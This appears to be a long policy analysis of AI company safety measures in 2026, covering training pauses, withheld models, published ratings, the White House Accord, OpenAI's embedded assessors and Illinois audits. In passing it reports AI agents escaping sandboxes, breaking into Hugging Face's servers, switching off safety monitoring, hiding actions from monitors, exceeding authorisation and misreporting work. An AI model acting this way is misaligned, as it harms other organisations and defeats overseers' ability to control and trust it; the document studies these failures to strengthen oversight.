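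Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI did smaller ones. The company's statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), pointed to Astra's results and the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had taken no part. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen the isolation of its training systems and expand its monitoring.

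It is hard to estimate how much work the pause delayed. OpenAI later described it as covering "certain frontier training", so other work presumably continued. Astra's release could have been delayed, but it had no public date to measure against.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety. His "we" could mean a safety body that ordered a stop, or executives who chose to stop.

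The slowdown on Astra is better evidence than a purely voluntary halt would be, because a published rule called for it. OpenAI could perhaps have looked for a way around the rule, as its critics say it did with GPT-5.3-Codex in February. But its models had just broken into another company's servers, and almost any management would have wanted to repair its test systems after that. If 90 per cent of companies with real authority to stop would pause after such an attack, and 80 per cent of those without it would too, the pause raises the probability that OpenAI has that authority from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent.

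The second pause followed the escape of 20 September. It covered both training the most capable models and running them inside the company, and it lasted 11 days by OpenAI's count, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some got out, moved between systems and reached the internet through badly configured services and previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and restarted training on 1 October.

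These results suggest that the pause did some good, since it closed routes that a model in training might have found later, but they do not show who could have prolonged it. OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it decided for itself whether it had met that condition. It announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after the event, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

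The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

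On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI said it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes this as a decision not to release the model to the public. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* calls it a delay and says the company's own researchers had voiced the concerns.

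OpenAI gave up something by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which Jain said was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks. But the company also had a commercial reason to wait, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over its agents' behaviour. Those circumstances may have made a public show of caution more attractive.

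If their concerns changed the decision, the researchers had at least the power to be heard. Neither report says who made the decision or mentions the Safety and Security Committee, which has the formal power to halt a release.

### Anthropic's delay

In August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic believed that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was convinced that the industry had to slow down so that safety work could keep up, as *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explained. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

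*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision to delay training. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment, and that it would wait longer if necessary.

The delay has some visible drawbacks for the company. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, the company postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own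 staff's use of one, though smaller research projects continued.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, the company would lose as much progress in a six-week halt as it would have lost in 12 weeks the year before. In the 12 months from the start of the halt, it would still make as much progress as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier rate.

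Investors do not seem to have taken the announcement as bad news. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic joined the stock market on 19 November and that its shares closed up 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. The share price is therefore not evidence that the delay was a sacrifice, though one day's rise can have many causes, and the company could still lose its lead over a rival because of the delay.

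A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the delay might be safetywashing. He suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to use those weeks and that computing power for the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is plausible for a blatant deception, but less so if the schedule would have slipped for several reasons and the essay mentioned only the most flattering one.

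An assessor could check this against the plans Anthropic made before the decision. If the processors, data and staff were ready in November and then stood idle or did less valuable work, Anthropic gave up a lot by delaying. If the new processors were not due until mid-December, it lost nothing by waiting for most of the six weeks.

No crisis forced this delay, so it is better evidence of caution than OpenAI's pauses. But it is no better evidence of stop authority, because executives who choose a delay can also choose when it ends. Amodei presented this one as a choice to hold the company to a higher standard, nine months after Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. We will learn more in January if Anthropic's security staff want more time and the people responsible for the next model do not.

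Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to improve later models. Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that the law should begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days for such work, so Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the one he wants for everybody. The difference fits his argument that competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it holds back alone, and it also shows how much restraint Anthropic thought it could manage.

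Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when this requires a sacrifice. He adds that sometimes it does not, and that at other times outside pressure forces its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

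Outside pressure can halt a release, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos to a few trusted organisations because the model was so good at finding security weaknesses. By 12 June the US government had barred the company from releasing it to foreigners, and it lifted the ban on 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A foreign customer who could not get Mythos that month might have wrongly credited Anthropic's safety staff with the government's decision.

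For each of these decisions, an assessor with access to the company could look for records that rule out the less flattering explanation.

| Decision | Another reason the company may have had | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | It had to repair its systems after the attack on Hugging Face | Who first proposed the pause, and whether anyone responsible for Astra objected |
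| OpenAI's September pause | It needed to show control after a second escape | Who approved the restart, and whether a refusal would have prevented it |
| The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | The model would have annoyed customers | The launch plan before the safety tests, and who cancelled it |
| Anthropic's delay | The training run was not ready | The November schedule for staff and processors |

### What published ratings measure

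Outsiders can't obtain these records, so they often turn to published ratings of AI companies. Most ratings rely on what companies write about themselves.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting their files. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what 16 companies had done to meet them. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator.

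The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their models' files, with an average of 17 per cent. That commitment had three indicators, on which the 16 companies together earned eight of a possible 48 points, and 11 companies earned none.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its files. It may have kept quiet to avoid helping thieves, or it may hardly develop models at all, as the researchers acknowledge. A point is limited evidence that a commitment had any effect, because the company might have done the same thing without one.

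The researchers did not use leaks, news reports or outside analyses. So they could not count Jan Leike's complaint in May 2024 that OpenAI's Superalignment team had struggled to get computing power, even though one indicator was whether companies empowered their trust and safety teams.

In a second rating, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of the companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

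| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |

The gap was widest for governance, which covers who decides and who checks. Low scores here are harder to excuse than low scores for risk analysis, because companies can borrow governance methods from older industries, while some methods for analysing AI's risks do not exist yet. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

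These findings help with the question of authority, because if a framework doesn't specify who can stop a release, nobody has a clear right to do so. But a company could raise its score by adding a sentence that gives its safety committee a veto, even if the chief executive would ignore it. Another company's head of safety might have stopped three launches, yet the company could score nothing because nobody wrote the practice down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were.

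A good score also does not show that a promise will last. Anthropic's framework ranked first in December 2025, two months before the company dropped its pause pledge.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes a broader rating, the AI Safety Index. For the latest edition, in summer 2026, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public data and information from the companies. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company received an A in any category.

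The graders also looked at changes over time, and accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The Index therefore covers part of the record of past decisions, and the graders criticised even its best-rated company. But they could see these changes because the commitments were public. They will probably never hear about an executive overruling a safety committee in private.

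Graders may also know less about a company that does not answer their questions. Four of the nine companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) did not respond to the institute's survey. Mistral, which came last, said that the method did not suit a company that publishes models for anyone to download and modify. A poor grade can therefore reflect bad practice, a lack of answers, or a disagreement about what good practice is.

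### The case for scoring what can be seen

The raters have good reasons to score documents. Wang, Huang and colleagues argue that companies that made high-profile commitments and say they support transparency can fairly be judged on what they disclose. Using only the companies' own material also treats them more equally, because a company does not lose points for attracting more journalists. Any company that thinks its score is too low can publish more. The researchers want future commitments to specify what would count as fulfilment and to require public evidence, for example in a report after six months.

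Stelling and colleagues add that comparing companies shows what is feasible. If one company publishes detailed thresholds or hires outside auditors, its rivals cannot easily call this impractical. A detailed score shows each company which gaps to close, and a low score may embarrass it in front of regulators or the engineers it hopes to hire. Repeated ratings can also reveal when a company has weakened its framework.

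Written commitments matter even when a company breaks them. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards only because OpenAI had published its requirements in a table. If the table had said that the company "may consider" safeguards, the release would have been just as risky, but critics could not have accused OpenAI of breaking a commitment.

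## Three AI safety measures judged by all the tests

Three measures from 2026 give outsiders a part in checking AI companies. Under the White House Accord, six technology companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board supervision. OpenAI has agreed to let four research organisations examine its models from inside the company. An Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. All three measures are so new that anyone applying the six tests has to rely mainly on their written terms.

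This section judges all three measures against the same harm. Suppose that an AI agent escapes from its developer's systems during training or testing and attacks other organisations' computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. The damage in this example exceeds a billion dollars because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause that much damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

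A measure passes a test if the evidence shows that it meets the test for this harm, and fails if the evidence shows that it does not. Otherwise the verdict is "not known". Judges can easily mistake "not known" for "fails". A company that has never published the number of people who review its alerts may have too few, or may have plenty and see no reason to say so. The judge should write "not known" and note which record would settle it. A company's silence is stronger evidence that something does not exist when the company would have had a good reason to announce it. For instance, a company that had given outsiders a veto over its releases would almost certainly have said so.

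### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four commitments almost in full. Each company promises to set up:

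- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team to ensure that these controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems
- assessments by an independent outside auditor or evaluator of whether the controls operate as intended
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find

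The Accord passes the first test, because a control that keeps an agent out of other people's computers would act before the damage. A document can pass this test easily, since it only has to name the right control. The Accord's weakness is the phrase "as intended", which sets the standard for both the internal team and the outside auditor. If a company designed its monitoring to check one agent in a hundred, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring operates as intended, although it would miss 99 escapes out of 100.

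The resources are not known, because the four commitments include no staff numbers, budgets or testing times. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Each company therefore finds its own auditor and agrees the work with it. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which might fill some of these gaps.

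The outside auditor has the authority to assess and report. The board committee has a stronger role, because it must "ensure any issues identified are remediated". Its members could take this as permission to delay a release until engineers fix a fault, but the commitments do not mention halting anything. They also do not define what makes a director independent.

One signatory's written veto is not enough for the Accord to pass the test of authority. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release on paper, but nobody outside the company knows what would happen if the executives refused to comply. An unused veto is not much evidence of weakness either, so the verdict on authority is "not known" even for OpenAI. The Accord does not require the other five companies to give their committees a veto.

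The companies can withdraw from the Accord at any time, so it fails that part of the reversibility test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but that adds no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that broke such a public promise. But Trump, whose appointees run the commission, told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

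The Accord sets no time limits, so it is not known whether the controls it requires would take effect while the harm can still be undone. A control that stops an escaped agent within a minute and one that takes three hours would both comply.

The best public evidence of how the controls work in practice comes from OpenAI, where agents switched off safety monitoring twice in October, within weeks of the signing. The internal controls failed, although the people who check them may have succeeded by finding the failure. These two incidents are too little evidence to judge six companies.

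The last test is whether the Accord has made any signatory give up something it wanted, which is not yet known. OpenAI has linked its new assessors to the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised embedded evaluators 17 days before the signing. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also let METR examine the risks from their internal AI agents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so promising to work with an outside evaluator was not a large change for these four companies. Nvidia and xAI did not take part in that exercise, so a judge would learn more from what they do next.

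The Accord still has some value. It gives critics a public text they can compare each company's conduct with, and it sends the auditors' findings to directors, who might otherwise never see them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the Accord in many ways a positive step but thinks it leaves important questions unanswered.

### The assessors inside OpenAI

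OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a post of 16 November 2026, introduced the four organisations that will work inside the company:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months. They will study whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
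- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, the tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.
- Goodfire, which builds tools for examining a model's internal calculations, will help to monitor and debug training runs. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

The reported terms for METR and Goodfire include no team size or end date. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

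#### Which faults they could find

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. METR reached a related conclusion in June after testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose cheating and concealment were fairly obvious. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches small offences would probably catch larger ones. But if a later model showed less misbehaviour, it might have improved, or it might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR wrote that nobody could tell which from ordinary pre-release tests, because distinguishing the two requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

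The new assessors will have some of that access. They can use early versions of models, training data and monitoring records, so they could find a dangerous tendency before an agent acted on it. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack in August could not do this because, according to MINT Research, the scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

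The measure therefore passes the first test for faults in the models and the monitoring, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Before the July attack, the responders advised against stopping the evaluation, and an assessor who studied only the model would not have examined that advice.

#### Resources and Altman's pledge

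The three August investigators spent six days at OpenAI, or 18 working days in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days if they work full time, nearly 30 times as many as the August team.

Their access is more limited. Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information would look bad. OpenAI selects the employees to whom Apollo may speak, although Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone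 else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

These terms do not match the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees can read them, and can talk to colleagues who are not on a list. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak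 to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A broken pledge and a lack of resources are separate findings. Transluce probably doesn't need to read anyone's messages to judge whether a set of tests covers deception. The limits matter more for Apollo, because an engineer might know about an incident that never reached the official records. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". It is not known whether the assessors have enough access for their own tasks. The most useful record would list what they asked for, what OpenAI refused and how long it took to answer.

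#### What they may publish

METR's June evaluation shows why publication rules matter. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post before it appeared. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

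Apollo has obtained better terms. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

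Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, and this rule could still hide a good deal. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitoring was off for a weekend. If Apollo can find the gap in the logs, it can report it. If it cannot, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that the company declined and how this limits its conclusions. A careful reader would notice that something was missing but might not learn what it was.

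The other organisations have different terms. According to Mowshowitz, Transluce will not be able to share results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, although an agent that escapes during training would be such a model.

#### Authority, reversibility and the record so far

The measure fails the authority test because none of the reported terms lets an assessor stop a training run or a release. If assessors had that power, OpenAI would have had good reason to advertise it.

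It also fails the withdrawal test, because the agreements with Apollo and Transluce are for short pilots that OpenAI can let lapse without anyone's permission. An agent could escape the month after the last assessor leaves. It is not known whether the assessors would act while harm can still be avoided. They could warn OpenAI about a model still in training, but that depends on how quickly they find a fault and whom they tell.

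There are no results yet to show how well they work in practice. One way to measure this would be to compare their findings with OpenAI's own. If OpenAI has recorded A incidents in a training run, the assessors independently find B, and C incidents appear on both lists, then a rough estimate of the total is

A × B / C

Suppose OpenAI has 40 incidents on its list, the assessors find 30, and 20 appear on both. The estimated total is 60. The two lists together contain 50 different incidents, so both have probably missed about ten. The true number could be much higher if some incidents are hard for anyone to see, because OpenAI and the assessors would then tend to miss the same ones. OpenAI could check for this by hiding staged records of well-concealed misbehaviour in the data and counting how many the assessors find.

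The record of past decisions is also empty, since no finding by these assessors has yet led OpenAI to publicly delay or cancel anything. It is too early to call the pilot a success or a failure. Its narrow scope may be a sensible start or the most that OpenAI will ever allow, and the promise of deeper access later should not count in its favour yet. But a company can also avoid a verdict by running pilots indefinitely, so whoever is judging the measure should decide now when to review it again. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. If it takes place on those terms, the first phase will have led to deeper access.

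### The audits in Illinois

Illinois passed its law in July 2026, becoming the third state, after California and New York, to regulate large AI developers in this way. It was the first to require an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A small company with an equally powerful model would not need an audit.

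Under the engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer could still replace a strict auditor after a year. Miles Brundage, who runs the auditing institute AVERI, has raised the idea that companies should pay their auditors but not select them. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the later text, still includes rules on audit access, reporting and publication.

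#### Following a bad framework faithfully

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which requires it to follow its own safety framework. The framework must cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. How much the audit helps against the escaping agent depends on what the framework requires. If it requires an automatic stop for every training run and some runs don't have one, the auditor should find them. But if it requires only a weekly review of the logs, the company could pass its audit and still lose control of an agent between reviews.

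The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. A bold auditor could use this assessment to criticise a weak framework. Companies have not yet written the frameworks that will apply in 2028, so the verdict on the first test is "not known".

It is also not known whether the auditors will have enough resources. They have a right to see all the materials they reasonably need, unredacted, a right that OpenAI's embedded assessors lack. But the company they audit may make them work on its premises and restrict their notes. The bill sets no minimum number of auditors or days, so a small team could spend its whole visit checking that the right documents exist.

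#### What follows a bad finding

If the auditor finds a serious departure from the rules, the report must describe and explain it and, where appropriate, recommend improvements. The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

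The bill does not require the company to follow the auditor's recommendations or to halt anything. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

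The audits fail the authority test. Another section of the bill looks more like a power to stop, because it forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. But the statement mainly gives the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

Of the three measures, only the audits pass the withdrawal test, because a company cannot repeal a state law. As in California, though, it can weaken the framework it is judged against. It could also follow a federal rule instead, but only one that the state has recognised as requiring equivalent or stricter audits. The Accord would probably not qualify, because it requires nothing.

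A yearly audit is too slow for many harms. Suppose a weakness appears at a random time and an agent exploits it three months later. The chance of an audit in between is one in four. If the agent exploits it after ten days, the chance is less than 3 per cent. Even if an audit happens in time, people must still write the report, read it and repair the weakness. For an attack that develops within days or weeks, the audits fail the second reversibility test. The bill also has faster measures, including a duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

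The first audits are more than a year away, so their operation and their effect on companies' decisions are not known.

### Measures that inform someone who can act

The embedded assessors and the Illinois auditors both fail the authority test in the table, which means that they cannot stop the harm alone. Neither OpenAI nor the state claimed that they could stop anything. They can still be useful, just as a smoke detector is useful even though it cannot put out a fire. The judge then has to ask whether their findings reach someone who can stop the harm, in time and in a usable form.

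The formula from the first step, which multiplies the chances of noticing a danger, deciding to act and acting successfully, shows roughly what assessors could add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's staff notice half of its dangerous weaknesses before an agent exploits them. Managers order a repair in 80 per cent of those cases, and 90 per cent of repairs work, so the company prevents 36 per cent of the possible attacks (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36). If assessors then find 40 per cent of the weaknesses that the staff missed, the two groups together notice 70 per cent. The company then prevents about 50 per cent of the possible attacks, provided managers treat the assessors' findings the same way as the staff's.

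If the managers act on only one in ten of the assessors' findings, the total rises from 36 per cent to just under 38. The assessors work equally hard and are right equally often in both cases. The difference is how often the managers act on their findings, and the judge cannot learn that from the quality of the reports.

Outside checks can also make a company's own staff less careful. In this example, with managers who take the assessors seriously, this would cancel out the assessors' help only if the staff came to notice just 17 per cent or so of the weaknesses. With managers who ignore nine findings in ten, a much smaller loss of vigilance would cancel it out.

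At OpenAI, the people who can act include the Safety and Security Committee and the engineers who run the training. The Accord could help, because its fourth commitment requires a board committee to receive outside evaluators' reports. If OpenAI follows it fully, evaluators who cannot stop a model will report to directors who have the formal power to do so. It is not known whether the directors will see the full reports or only edited ones, or how soon. A judge with access to the company could ask the committee's chair when he received each finding.

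Published reports can reach people outside the company too. California's attorney general has already sued OpenAI, and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. A state that wants a court to order changes needs evidence of what went wrong and what would prevent it. Outside assessors can supply some of this evidence, unless the company has removed it from their reports. METR addressed that problem in its review of the four companies by stating that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers of Apollo's reports can check for a similar statement.

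The verdicts below apply to the escaping agent and to the evidence available at the end of November 2026.

| Test | White House Accord | Assessors inside OpenAI | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path to the harm | Passes | Passes | Not known |
| Resources | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Authority to stop | Not known | Fails | Fails |
| Reversibility: safe from withdrawal by the company | Fails | Fails | Passes |
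| Reversibility: acts while the harm can be undone | Not known | Not known | Fails |
| Operation | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Past decisions | Not known | Not known | Not known |

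## How a nominal measure is given real power

Under the Illinois bill, an AI developer picks its own auditor and may pay it. Heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had a similar arrangement from 1996, and most of the audit reports were worthless until a field experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's pollution regulator considered plants' audit reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them, even though the audit rules looked strict. Audit teams needed degrees in relevant sciences, had to requalify every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. The regulator could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report, and could close a plant that submitted no audit. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors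 were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For two years, the new system worked as follows:

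- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

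Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect to be checked. The repeat readings for particles in chimney smoke show what those auditors had been doing.

| Readings just within the legal limit (75–100% of it) | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for these particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal, and the new system cut that share by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors cannot fully explain the improvement.

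The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70 per cent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when it was just above the limit.

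The evidence on reporting is stronger than the evidence on pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference in pollution. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. They tested the changes as a package, so they could not measure what each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. The researchers warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

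### Giving someone responsibility for the result

Inside a company, a measure's success may depend less on auditors than on whether anyone has the job of making it work. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, studied this in programmes meant to bring more women and black people into management, which an employer can run for years without promoting anyone.

They combined federal workforce data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of the employers' practices. Some employers had made particular staff or a committee responsible for diversity. Others had tried to reduce managers' bias through training and feedback, or to reduce isolation through mentoring and networking. Assigning responsibility led to the broadest increases in diversity among managers. Training and feedback had the least effect, although they worked better where somebody was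 also responsible for results. Kalev told the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007) that people wrongly assume the solution is "just to reverse the cause", for example by training prejudice out of managers.

This is probably because someone responsible for the programme notices when a department ignores it. But the study was not an experiment, and the employers who appointed such people may already have been keener on change. Those employers could also count their managers to see whether anything had improved. The head of safety at an AI company has no similar count, and could easily end up responsible for completing paperwork rather than improving safety.

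A nominal policy can also take effect because the staff change. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting policy mainly for appearances. The agency brought in people who believed in the policy to run it, and began to follow it as they gained influence. This is a single case, and the process was too slow to help with a release due next month. A company can also interrupt it by moving or dismissing those people. Still, the case is a reason not to abolish a safety team just because it is weak.

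### Which companies keep their promises

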